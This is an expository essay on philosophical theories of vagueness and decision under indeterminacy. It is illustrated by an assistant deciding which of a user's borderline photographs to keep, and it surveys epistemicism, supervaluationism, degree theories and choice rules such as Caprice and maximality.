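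Epistemicism is attractive to an extrapolator for a practical reason: it treats every gap in a person's standards as uncertainty. Williams points out that if epistemicism is right, we need no special theory of how to act in borderline cases. We can use the methods we already use when a witness is unreliable or a measurement is inexact.

Suppose the assistant thinks that Mara's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5. The photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is worth keeping if the threshold is 5 or lower, and the chance of that is 0.5. Wrongly deleting a photograph costs 10, because it is gone forever, and wrongly keeping one costs 1, because it only takes up space. The expected losses are:

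- keeping: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- deleting: 0.5 × 10 = 5

The assistant should keep the photograph. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a photograph is worth keeping, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for keeping it and 10*p* for deleting it. Deleting is better only if *p* is below 1/11, which means a score below about 4.59. The assistant could also compare these losses with the loss from asking Mara.

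Whether such a calculation is legitimate may depend on what the uncertainty is about. Williams considers an outcome that is worth 1 if some vague condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the uncertainty is about a matter of *fact*, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the condition holds gives the outcome an expected value of 0.5, and so should prefer an alternative worth 0.8. But if the uncertainty is about what is *valuable*, Williams thinks they should not average over it. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and they can't tell whether to prefer the alternative. Williams leans towards treating an epistemicist's uncertainty as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way. The question is easier for the assistant than for a moral philosopher, because the assistant is trying to find out a fact about Mara, not what is valuable in itself.

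### Where do the probabilities come from?

A weather forecaster who often gives a 50% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about half of those days. If the boundary is unknowable, the assistant can't do the same for its borderline photographs, because nobody will ever find out how many were really worth keeping.

The even spread from 4.5 to 5.5 is therefore an assumption. If the assistant spread its confidence evenly over the *square* of the threshold instead, which is just as consistent with the evidence, the chance that the photograph is worth keeping would be 0.475. If wrongly deleting the photograph is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the assistant would still keep it, and would do so even if the chance were as low as 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, however, the even spread gives a tie and the other spread favours deleting, so the decision depends on an arbitrary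 choice of scale.

The assistant could avoid assigning a single probability. Williams notes that some philosophers represent uncertainty as a range of probabilities, and others as suspended judgement. With a range from 0.2 to 0.8, keeping has an expected loss between 0.2 and 0.8 and deleting between 2 and 8, so keeping is better across the whole range. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the range doesn't settle which option is better. The assistant could also show Mara the photograph on ten different days and treat six votes for "keep" as a probability of 0.6. But Williamson denies that we can reduce truth to "the statistics of assent and dissent", so an epistemicist needs a further reason to think that her votes track the hidden boundary.

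Another objection is that this may not be uncertainty at all. We hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we don't know. Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, contrasts this with the case of a glass that is two-thirds full. Someone who knew all the relevant facts would still not want to say whether it is "pretty full". Similarly, Mara might hope to find out where she took a picture, but it would be strange for her to hope that her threshold turns out to be below 5. Epistemicists have to say that these reactions rest on a mistaken idea of vagueness.

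### Private standards and public words

An epistemicist needs a boundary in Mara's standard that stays fixed however she feels and that her answers never fully reveal. If she had to decide about a photograph right now, she would presumably either keep it or delete it. But the boundary between those choices would move when she was tired or nostalgic, and an assistant could find it, at least roughly, by showing her photographs. So Williamson's account may fit one person no better than a whole community, even though no other speakers disagree with Mara about what she finds worth keeping.

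Millions of speakers use a public word over centuries, and many of them defer to dictionaries and experts. Together they may fix the word's boundary more precisely than any of them knows. Mara has 200 judgements, her dispositions to make more, and whatever else she cares about. When those dispositions vary from day to day, there is much less that could settle where her boundary lies. Her standard is therefore less likely than a public word to have a boundary that is both sharp and unknowable. The assistant can still use probabilities for her, but it has less reason to think they are probabilities of anything beyond what she would say.

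### The landscape and the portrait

*Epistemicism and Commensurability* (Forrester 2022) extends the view to hard comparisons. Forrester holds that, of any two good things, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that they only *appear* incommensurable because we don't know which. One of Forrester's arguments is that other theories posit extra structure in value and then have to explain it. In a series of landscapes running from clearly worse than the portrait to clearly better, Chang needs one point where parity begins and another where it ends, whereas an epistemicist needs only the point where the landscapes become better than the portrait.

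Chang's coffee-and-tea case is harder for this view. An epistemicist has to say that one drink tastes better to the person, or that the two taste exactly equally good, and that she can't tell which even though she has just tasted both. That seems less plausible than saying a committee has overlooked a small difference in talent between two philosophers.

If Forrester is right, the assistant can treat Mara's album like her borderline photograph. With her weight equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the landscape has a 9 in 13 chance of being better. Its expected score is 5.5 and the portrait's is 5.0, so the landscape should get the place.

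Williams raises a difficulty about small improvements. Suppose the portrait had a memory value of 9 instead of 8. Both expected scores would then be 5.5, and each picture would have an even chance of being better. Raising the landscape's quality to 9.2 lifts its expected score to 5.6, which breaks the tie. Yet people facing a hard choice stay torn after an improvement like this, and Chang says they may still choose either option.

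An epistemicist can explain part of this. The improvement raises the chance that the landscape is better only from 50% to about 54%, so Mara would still be almost as unsure which picture is better. But the calculation settles which one she should choose, while Chang claims that she remains free to choose either. An assistant that maximizes expected value would take that freedom away.

### The stability of moral words

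Williamson's explanation of our ignorance requires that boundaries shift when use shifts. Williams objects that the boundaries of basic moral words don't. His argument uses *Moral Twin Earth*, a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in 1992. On Earth, people's use of "permissible" follows the consequences of actions, but on Twin Earth it follows Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In both places, people use the word to guide action and to assign praise and blame. A visitor from Earth would think that people on Twin Earth were wrong about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. So even a large difference in use doesn't change the meaning of "permissible".

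A word's meaning might resist large shifts but still allow tiny ones. Williams thinks the meaning of "permissible" resists both. If the two planets differed only over borderline cases, their inhabitants would still disagree about the same thing. If Williams is right, the boundary of "permissible" is stable, and Williamson's explanation of why we can't know it fails. Domosławski defends an epistemicist account of moral vagueness that aims to avoid this objection.

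The objection has little force against Mara's taste in photographs. If Mara had a twin with a slightly higher threshold, we would say that they had different standards, and neither would be wrong. The objection matters more when her standard includes moral judgements, such as whether her promise to her sister covers the picture of the car park.

The extrapolator may be able to keep its probabilities even in moral cases. Williams prefers another theory, which Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron applied to the future. On their view, whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow may be unsettled in the world itself, yet we can reasonably be uncertain whether they will. If we can be uncertain in the ordinary way about something unsettled, expected-loss calculations don't depend on Williamson's account of meaning.

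### Theories of vagueness in AI research

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that different groups of AI researchers have adopted different theories of vagueness without reflecting on them. The paper matches groups to theories as follows.

| Theory of vagueness | Group in AI research | Assumption about values | Preferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: the boundary exists, but we may not know it | Researchers on value alignment and existential risk | One option is always better, worse or equal | Learning preferences from behaviour |
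| Ontic incomparabilism: no description of the world is uniquely right | Critics who stress the plurality of values | No single scheme covers everyone's values | Refusing unsuitable systems |
| Semantic indeterminism: a community's agreement fixes what its words mean | Researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency | Definitions are fuzzy and vary between communities | Checking for equitable outcomes |

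Dobbe and colleagues think each approach is incomplete and that developers need all these kinds of feedback, as well as ways for the people affected to dissent. They object that learning preferences from behaviour works badly when people reveal little, or when watching them would amount to surveillance.

The match with epistemicism is loose. Dobbe and colleagues cite the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who proposed that a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Someone can accept this proposal and still believe that some preferences are incomplete. Russell's proposal also relies on evidence to reduce the uncertainty, whereas Williamson thinks no evidence we could gather would locate the boundary. The hope of learning exact preferences from enough data is closer to a weaker doctrine that Kerr and Scharp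 call *technological epistemicism*.

### Does a classifier find the boundary or draw it?

Technological epistemicists agree with Williamson that vague words have sharp boundaries that we don't know, but they think better technology could reveal them. Kerr and Scharp argue that companies now record so much of what people say and do that the pattern of use is no longer unknowable. They also deny that every use affects meaning. Linguists test their theories of meaning mainly against judgements about which sentences contradict each other, mean the same or follow from one another. For example, "He buttered the bread in the kitchen" follows from "He buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight". Since people would not easily have judged such things differently, Kerr and Scharp conclude that meanings are more stable than Williamson supposed.

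Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app answers that it is lavender. Chatbots that accept photographs now answer such questions, but an answer is not by itself evidence of a boundary. In Kerr and Scharp's more realistic example, botanists know a plant's genetics and biochemistry but can't tell whether it counts as an orchid. An AI system trained on expert classifications predicts that it does. Kerr and Scharp say that the word "orchid" then becomes less vague, because the system has drawn on patterns of use that already made the plant an orchid.

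The example assumes what it needs to show, because it stipulates that the plant is an orchid. The point about linguistics also supports the opposite conclusion. Judgements about buttered bread are stable, but they don't settle where mauve ends and lavender begins. If only such judgements fix meaning, they leave more of the boundary open. Kerr and Scharp suspect that only some vagueness is ignorance, and that in other cases our use of a word, or the world itself, leaves the matter unsettled. If they are right, technology could remove only the vagueness that is ignorance.

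A classifier with a cut-off will put every photograph on one side or the other, whether or not Mara's own standard has a boundary. Suppose two models reproduce all 200 of her judgements, one with a threshold of 4.8 and the other with 5.2. They classify the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 differently, so at least one of the thresholds came from the way its model was built or trained. The assistant could collect more of her judgements and see whether differently designed models converge. If they do, and they also predict her later decisions, the threshold they share probably reflects something about her. If she keeps the same photograph on half of the days she sees it, there may be no threshold for them to converge on.

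Kerr and Scharp add that people will not accept what an AI system tells them about their own words unless it can explain itself. An explanation would help Mara see where a verdict came from. "You kept six other pictures of this beach" is about her standard, while "the cut-off is 5.03" may be only about the model. But if she accepts the number and sorts her photographs by it from then on, 5.03 will become her threshold, even if she had no exact one before.

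## Supervaluationism: what every admissible sharpening agrees on

Supervaluationists think that Mara never had an exact threshold for a model to find. If one model reproduces her 200 judgements with a threshold of 4.8 and another with 5.2, both have completed her standard acceptably, and neither is closer to the truth. Her standard settles only what all the acceptable completions agree on.

An *admissible sharpening* makes a vague standard precise without changing any of its clear verdicts. Each admissible sharpening of Mara's standard consists of a weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 and a threshold *t* from 4.5 to 5.5. A claim is *determinately true* if it is true on every admissible sharpening, *determinately false* if it is false on every one, and *indeterminate* otherwise. For example, "the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is worth keeping" is indeterminate.

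The classic statement of the theory is Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), which treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine invents a word, "nice", with only two rules. A number is nice if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. Nobody could discover whether 14 is nice, because the rules don't cover it. Fine compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague one to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion". He thinks anyone who understands a vague word also grasps how to make it more precise. If so, an assistant learning Mara's standard has to learn which completions she would accept, as well as what she has clearly decided.

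Fine defines a sentence as true when it is true on *every* sharpening, and he argues that only this definition meets all of the following conditions. In a fully precise language, sentences should be true or false in the ordinary way. Making a language more precise should never change the truth value of a sentence that was already true or false. It should be possible to keep sharpening until nothing is vague, and to settle any indeterminate sentence either way. Fine calls his definition a principle of non-pedantry, because "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

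### Penumbral connections

Indeterminate claims can still constrain each other. If one photograph is worth keeping, so is any other that is better in both quality and memory value, because it scores higher at every weight. This holds even if both photographs are borderline cases. Fine calls such a relation a *penumbral connection*.

These connections are his main argument against theories that add a third truth value, "indefinite", and derive a compound sentence's value from the values of its parts. Suppose one photograph scores 5.2 at every weight and another scores 4.8. "The 5.2 is worth keeping and the 4.8 isn't" is indefinite, since it is true only if the threshold is above 4.8 and no higher than 5.2. "The 4.8 is worth keeping and the 5.2 isn't" is false at every threshold. Both sentences join two indefinite claims with "and", so no rule based only on the values of the parts can give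 the right answer for both. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". It is false that the blob is pink and red, but indefinite whether it is pink and small.

Penumbral connections also hold between words. If "disposable" means "not worth keeping", the boundaries of "disposable" and "worth keeping" move together, and every sharpening makes each photograph one or the other, but not both. So on Fine's theory no photograph can be neither worth keeping nor disposable, as one was under Williamson's rule.

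An assistant that considers photographs one at a time can miss such a connection. Suppose Mara has a superb street scene (*Q* = 9, *M* = 3) and a poor snapshot of her late father (*Q* = 3, *M* = 9). The street scene scores 6.6 if *w* is 0.4 but only 5.4 if *w* is 0.6, so at the higher weight it fails if the threshold is 5.5. The snapshot's scores are the reverse, so it fails that threshold at the lower weight. Neither is determinately worth keeping. But at every weight one of them scores at least 6, so it is determinately true that *at least one* is worth keeping. Deleting both would go against every admissible sharpening of her standard.

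### The last photograph worth keeping

In the sorites series of 81 photographs, the last one worth keeping is photograph 36 if the threshold is 5.5 and photograph 46 if it is 4.5. For every threshold in Mara's range, the series has a last photograph worth keeping. The premise "if a photograph is worth keeping, so is the next" is therefore false on every sharpening, and the argument fails without any change to the rules of inference.

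No step is determinately false. Of the 80 steps, 69 are determinately true. The other 11, which start from photographs 36 to 46, are each false on some sharpenings and true on the rest. For example, the step from photograph 41 to 42 is false only if the threshold is above 4.9 and no higher than 5.0.

On this solution, it is determinately true that some photograph is the last one worth keeping, but no particular photograph is determinately the last. This is counterintuitive, because we normally expect a true claim that something exists to have a true instance. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular photograph to be the last on every sharpening, and none is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this resolves the paradox but conflicts with other intuitions. Rosanna Keefe accepts the conflict because she thinks the theory does better overall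 than its rivals.

Fine tries to make the result less strange by comparing it with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, although neither half is true on both meanings. Michael Tye objected that a sentence has to mean something definite before logic applies to it. If so, the most we can say of a vague sentence is that it *would* be true if someone sharpened it. In Nicholas Smith's more modest version of the theory, "true on every acceptable interpretation" is a convenient way of talking and not a special kind of truth.

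The modest version is enough for an extrapolator. The assistant needs to know whether an action fits Mara's standard however she might complete it, and it can do this without deciding whether to call the result "truth". It also has good reason to give weight to unanimity, even though no single sharpening is Mara's real standard. A sharpening is any precise standard that respects her clear verdicts and the connections between them, so whatever all the sharpenings agree on already follows from what she has settled.

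### Keep, delete and undecided

To sort Mara's photographs, the assistant has to consider both vague numbers together. As the weight varies from 0.4 to 0.6, a photograph's score differs from the average of *Q* and *M* by at most a tenth of the difference between them. If *Q* = 8 and *M* = 2, for example, the average is 5 and the score ranges from 4.4 to 5.6. A photograph is determinately worth keeping if its lowest score is at least 5.5, and determinately not worth keeping if its highest score is below 4.5.

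| Photograph | Score if *w* = 0.4 | Score if *w* = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* = 9, *M* = 7 | 8.2 | 7.8 | Keep |
| *Q* = 7, *M* = 5 | 6.2 | 5.8 | Keep |
| *Q* = 6, *M* = 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 | Undecided |
| *Q* = 5, *M* = 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Undecided |
| *Q* = 8, *M* = 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 | Undecided |
| Landscape (*Q* = 9, *M* = 2) | 6.2 | 4.8 | Undecided |
| Grandmother's portrait (*Q* = 2, *M* = 8) | 4.4 | 5.6 | Undecided |
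| *Q* = 3, *M* = 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Delete |

On a chart with *Q* on one axis and *M* on the other, "keep" and "delete" each cover 33.75% of the area, and the undecided region covers the remaining 32.5%. The share of Mara's photographs in each region depends on how their scores are distributed.

Some undecided photographs fail on more sharpenings than others. The one with *Q* = 6 and *M* = 5 fails only if the weight is above 0.5 and the threshold is above 5.4, while the one with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 fails at half the thresholds in the range. For the machine-made birthday picture, a sharpening also has to specify whether memory value counts only genuine records. The picture stays under one reading and is removed under the other, so it is undecided too.

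If the assistant has established that a photograph is worth keeping, it can conclude that the photograph is determinately worth keeping, because on Fine's theory truth is truth on every sharpening. Ordinary logic would then let it infer that a photograph that is not determinately worth keeping is not worth keeping. That inference fails here, because the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is not determinately worth keeping but is worth keeping on many sharpenings. Williamson counts such failures against supervaluationism, because they affect several standard forms of argument. For the assistant, they mainly mean that it shouldn't treat "undecided" as a weak form of "delete". The theory doesn't settle what to do with undecided photographs, so *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) adds a separate account of choice.

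### Sets of utility functions

The choice for Mara's album depends only on the weight. The landscape ranks higher if *w* is 0.4 and the portrait ranks higher if *w* is 0.6, so it is indeterminate which is better. It is still determinate that one is better or they tie, because every sharpening ranks them somehow.

Economists have a formal theory with a similar structure. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries are complete and meet a few other conditions, a single utility function represents them, so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) developed a parallel theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. It uses a single function that gives the preferred option a higher number whenever the person has a preference.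 For Mara, the score at a weight of 0.5 is such a function. But it also ranks the landscape above the portrait, and the function doesn't distinguish this ranking from her actual preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem by using a set of functions, *U*. Lottery *p* is at least as good as lottery *q* if and only if

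E<sub>*p*</sub>(*u*) ≥ E<sub>*q*</sub>(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E<sub>*p*</sub>(*u*) is the expected value of *u* in lottery *p*. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference and is not indifferent either. Dubra and colleagues proved that, given a mild technical condition on the prizes, such a set exists exactly when preferences satisfy two familiar axioms. *Independence* requires that if *p* is at least as good as *q*, this remains so after we mix both with the same chance of some third lottery. *Continuity* requires that if one series of lotteries is at least as good as another at every step, the same holds for the lotteries they approach in the limit.

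"Better" can be defined in two ways here. In Dubra and colleagues' theorem, an option is better if no function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) studies the stricter case in which every function ranks the better option higher. If one photograph ties with another at a weight of 0.6 and beats it at every lower weight, for example, it is better under the first definition but not the second.

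More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. For Mara, the scores at weights 0.4 and 0.6 give the same comparisons as the scores at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, because the score at any weight in between is an average of the two. The assistant can therefore compare two photographs by checking only the weights 0.4 and 0.6.

A lottery between two options can be determinately better than a third option even if neither of the two is. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between the landscape and the portrait. The expected score is 5.3 if *w* is 0.4 and 5.2 if *w* is 0.6, so the coin toss is determinately better than the photograph that always scores 5. Yet neither picture is determinately better than that photograph, since the landscape can score as little as 4.8 and the portrait as little as 4.4. Someone who rejects this result has to reject one of the theory's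 assumptions, most likely independence.

Philosophers who believe in incommensurability can use the same structure without treating it as vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, call a preference ordering *permissible* if a person may reasonably have it. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally, and incommensurable if the orderings disagree. On this view, it is false that the landscape is better, so this is a case of hard indeterminacy in Broome's sense, not vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a supervaluationist could adopt their model by reinterpreting the orderings as sharpenings. This reinterpretation would not change the calculations for the album.

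### Wang's ensemble of reward models

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to jurors inside one person's head. Wang turns this comparison into a design for an AI agent with several reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. Engineers usually combine such an *ensemble* by voting or averaging, but Wang proposes requiring unanimity. If all the models rate one option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all rate two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the agent has identified a hard choice.

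Two models, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, would be enough for Mara's album. They rank the landscape and the portrait differently, and a small improvement doesn't change that. Even a landscape of perfect quality would score only 5.2 at a weight of 0.6, against 5.6 for the portrait. Both models rank a photograph with *Q* = 6 and *M* = 5 above one with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5. The ensemble therefore separates two comparisons that looked alike at a fixed weight of 0.5.

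Wang distinguishes his proposal from *robust optimization*, a family of methods for making decisions that hold up under uncertainty. He says that robust optimization uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one of them is correct, whereas his ensemble uses a set of precise weights and assumes that none is uniquely correct. The mathematical difference is small, since two weights can give the same comparisons as a whole range. The more important difference is how the agent uses the weights. A typical robust method selects the option with the best worst case. It would choose the landscape, whose worst score is 4.8, over the portrait, whose worst score is 4.4, while an agent using Wang's ensemble would report that the choice is hard.

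Wang proposes the ensemble as a concept and has not tested its feasibility. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. He suggests that engineers could adapt existing techniques from robust optimization, including some used to align language models.

Two practical problems seem likely. The first is that trained models rarely give exactly equal numbers, so they could disagree about Mara's two nearly identical frames and make the choice look hard. The agent would have to ignore differences below some threshold, which someone would have to choose. The second is that models could disagree because one has misread a photograph, when only differences in their weights should cause disagreement. Training several models from different random starting points would therefore not be enough. The models need to read the photographs in the same way, with weights that cover the range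 Mara's judgements allow.

### Which sharpenings are admissible?

An admissible sharpening respects every clear verdict, but "clear" is vague too. Suppose only one of Mara's 200 judgements rules out weights above 0.6, and she made it late at night. The admissible range stops at 0.6 if that judgement is clear, but extends slightly higher if it was a slip. There may be no fact about how tired she had to be for the judgement not to count. This is *higher-order vagueness*, which is vagueness about where the borderline cases begin and end.

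The size of the undecided region depends on which weights and thresholds are admissible. If only weights from 0.45 to 0.55 and thresholds from 4.75 to 5.25 are admissible, the region shrinks from 32.5% of the chart to about 18%. With weights from 0.35 to 0.65 and thresholds from 4.25 to 5.75, it grows to about 44%. The difficulty over the album disappears if no weight above 0.53 is admissible, because the landscape is then determinately better than the portrait.

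Higher-order vagueness threatens supervaluationism because it revives the epistemicists' complaint that rival theories also have hidden boundaries. Supervaluationism would have two, one on each side of the undecided region.

Fine responds by repeating the method. We can choose the set of admissible sharpenings in different acceptable ways, choose among those sets in different acceptable ways, and so on. If the levels stop making a difference at some point, we can require truth on every sharpening that has any claim to be admissible, and all doubtful cases then count as clearly borderline. Otherwise, the set of admissible sharpenings is itself irreducibly vague. Fine finds no natural place to stop, and admits that we seem to have no intuitions beyond the second or third level. He later proposed treating vagueness instead as a feature of a whole range of cases, not of any single case.

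Other philosophers, including Crispin Wright, deny that higher-order vagueness exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them point out that people never talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Their opponents reply that people also avoid repeating "know" several times in a row because it is confusing, even though the resulting sentences make sense. The denial is hard to accept in Mara's case, because she may well be unsure whether a photograph scoring 5.5 is clearly worth keeping or only nearly so.

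Higher-order vagueness is a limited problem for an extrapolator. Penumbral connections don't depend on the exact range of admissible sharpenings, so if one photograph is worth keeping, another that is better on both features is too. Mistaking one candidate range for another can move photographs into or out of the undecided region. But if the two ranges share at least one sharpening, the mistake can't turn a settled "keep" into a settled "delete", or the reverse, because the shared sharpening would have to give both verdicts.

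An assistant still has to store exact numbers, and the edges of its range will be partly arbitrary. Widening the range makes a wrong "keep" or "delete" less likely but leaves more photographs undecided. If the assistant admitted every weight and threshold that anyone could defend, it could decide very few photographs.

### Degrees of truth

Supervaluationism treats a photograph that passes on nearly every sharpening the same as one that passes on hardly any, while degree theories distinguish them. If all thresholds from 4.5 to 5.5 count equally, "worth keeping" is true to degree 0.9 of a photograph that always scores 5.4, and to degree 0.1 of one that always scores 4.6. But a common rule for combining degrees gives a sentence joined by "and" the lower degree of its two parts. By this rule, it is true to degree 0.3 that the 4.8 photograph is worth keeping and the 5.2 one isn't, although no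 sharpening allows this. We can avoid the mistake by measuring the share of sharpenings on which the whole sentence is true, which here is zero.

Hájek and Rabinowicz apply the same idea to comparisons. They think Einstein and Bach are incommensurable as geniuses, but that Einstein becomes easier to favour as we replace Bach with Chopin and then Schumann. If nearly all permissible orderings rank one option above another, they call the first *almost better*. The landscape is better than the portrait on nine thirteenths of Mara's range, which is a majority but too small a share to make it almost better.

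Unlike "better", "almost better" is not always transitive. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings, which from best to worst are 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. Yet all three rank option 1 above option 4. So a series of changes, here from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, can look like an improvement at each step and still end with something worse than the starting point. This cannot happen with Mara's photographs while only one weight is in doubt, but it could if her standard had more features.

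Hájek and Rabinowicz use this result against an argument of Derek Parfit's about a series of populations. Each population is much larger than the one before and has slightly worse lives, but seems better overall. If each really is better, then an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. This conclusion doesn't follow if some of the steps are only "almost better". *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls their proposal a step forward but contends that avoiding the conclusion this way has serious drawbacks.

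The numbers are as hard to justify as an epistemicist's probabilities, because the degree of 0.9 also depends on the assumption that all thresholds count equally. Hájek and Rabinowicz choose their weights to fit the comparisons we already accept, and warn against reading too much into the exact figures. Also, if the assistant averages each photograph's scores over all the weights, each photograph has a single score again, and the assistant can no longer tell that the album choice was undecided.

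## Choosing when admissible sharpenings disagree

An assistant that keeps Mara's whole range of weights can tell that the last place in her album is undecided, but it still needs a rule for choosing a picture to put there.

### Alpha and the broker

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams looks for such a rule with another story about Alpha and the Cabinet. The Cabinet, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen invented for a 1990 book, is a machine that makes it indeterminate whether Alpha survives as Omega. Before she goes in, a broker offers her an investment. If she pays $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. If she refuses, she can spend the money on a last party. Alpha cares only about what happens to herself, and she knows exactly what the machine will do.

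Her life up to the Cabinet counts for −100, further years for +100, riches for +100 and the party for +10. That gives these totals:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha and building somebody else, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting one of −40, so she should invest. The Cabinet involves no such chances. She has nothing left to find out, and she can't work out how much weight to give each column just from knowing that it is indeterminate which one is right.

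Williams imagines many duplicates of Alpha who all receive the same offer, and asks how they should respond. If they all refused however large Omega's prize was, they would be treating Omega as a stranger, and if they all invested however small it was, they would be treating Omega as themselves, so either policy would settle a question that is supposed to be unsettled. They might all invest once the prize passed a certain size, but people respond that way to a chance, and he thinks only epistemicists and believers in degrees of truth can justify doing so here. That leaves the possibility that some duplicates invest and others refuse for the same prize.

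The last step is only as strong as the case against those two theories, and Williams presents the argument as a sketch. The argument also assumes that identity is what matters in survival, which Parfit denied. But it makes it plausible that a choice can have more than one acceptable answer even when the chooser knows all the facts.

### Four rules for the last place

To compare the rules, suppose the album has a third candidate, the plain photograph, with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5. It scores 5 at every weight.

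- *Caprice*, which Brian Weatherson named, permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. It permits the landscape, which is best at weights below 7/13, and the portrait, which is best above that. It rules out the plain photograph, because one of the other two always scores at least 5.2.
- *Randomize* tells the chooser to select at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If all weights count equally, the landscape has a chance of 9/13 and the portrait 4/13.
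- *Maximality* permits any option unless a single rival beats it on every sharpening. It permits all three pictures, because the plain one beats the landscape by 5.0 to 4.8 if *w* is 0.6 and beats the portrait by 5.0 to 4.4 if *w* is 0.4.
- *Averaging* requires the option with the highest average score. The landscape averages 5.5 and the other two average 5.0, so the landscape gets the place.

With only two options, Caprice and maximality agree, apart from some ties. With three, they can disagree about compromises. Williams describes a patient on the borderline between life and death. An expensive, excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment is best in neither case. Doctors who were merely unsure whether the patient was alive might sensibly hedge by giving the cheap treatment. If it is instead indeterminate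 whether the patient is alive, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, while maximality allows it.

Caprice gives the better result by ruling out the plain photograph, since a coin toss between the other two pictures is determinately better. Maximality also rules out the photograph once the assistant counts the toss as an option.

The ban on compromise is less general than the medical case suggests, because it depends on having no other sharpenings between the two. Suppose a slightly better photograph, which always scores 5.5, replaces the plain one. It loses to the landscape if *w* is 0.4 and to the portrait if *w* is 0.6. But if *w* is 0.55, it beats both, because the portrait scores 5.3 and the landscape 5.15. Caprice therefore permits it, as long as the assistant considers the weights in the middle. An assistant needs the whole range of weights to apply Caprice to three or more options.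 If it stored only 0.4 and 0.6, it could still compare any two photographs correctly, but it would wrongly reject this one.

If the scores work like Mara's and the weights are evenly spread, the average score is the score at the middle weight, so averaging never picks a picture that Caprice forbids. The problem is that when Caprice permits more than one picture, averaging can require a particular one, and which one depends on exactly where the range of weights ends. If Mara's weights ran from 0.45 to 0.65, the middle would be 0.55, and averaging would require the portrait instead of the landscape.

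### Two sealed folders

So far, the assistant has known which picture it was choosing. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raised a problem about choosing between incommensurable things without knowing which is which. In Mara's case, suppose a fair coin decides which of two sealed folders gets the landscape and which gets the portrait. The assistant then improves the quality of the picture in the right-hand folder by 0.2. It has to choose a folder for the album without looking inside.

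The right-hand folder has an expected score of 5.42, against 5.30 for the other folder, if *w* is 0.4, and 5.28 against 5.20 if *w* is 0.6. Every sharpening favours it, since it offers the same chances of the same pictures with a little extra quality. But either the right-hand folder holds the improved landscape and the other holds the portrait, or it holds the improved portrait and the other holds the landscape. The sharpenings disagree in both cases, so the assistant knows that if it looked, it would find no verdict for the right-hand folder.

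Hare favours *prospectism*, the view that we should compare prospects, over *deferentialism*, the view that we should defer to what we would prefer if we knew all the facts. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that prospectism permits a series of choices that the chooser knows will end in a sure loss. The objection is serious, but it applies to any rule that lets people choose freely in each hard case.

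The problem matters for extrapolation because idealization usually works by adding information. A fully informed Mara would have no preference between the contents of the folders, so an assistant that asked only what she would want could ignore the improvement. That seems wrong, because over a thousand such albums, always taking the right-hand folder would give about the same mix of landscapes and portraits as always taking the left, with every picture slightly better. The assistant should therefore also apply her standard to the prospects it faces before anyone opens the folders.

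### Picking and tossing a coin

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 article "Picking and Choosing" distinguishes two ways of selecting something. People *choose* when they have a reason to take one option over another. They *pick* when they are indifferent between the options but want one of them, like a shopper taking one of many identical cans of soup. Mara's two nearly identical frames call for picking, but the album doesn't clearly do so, because each picture has an advantage the other lacks.

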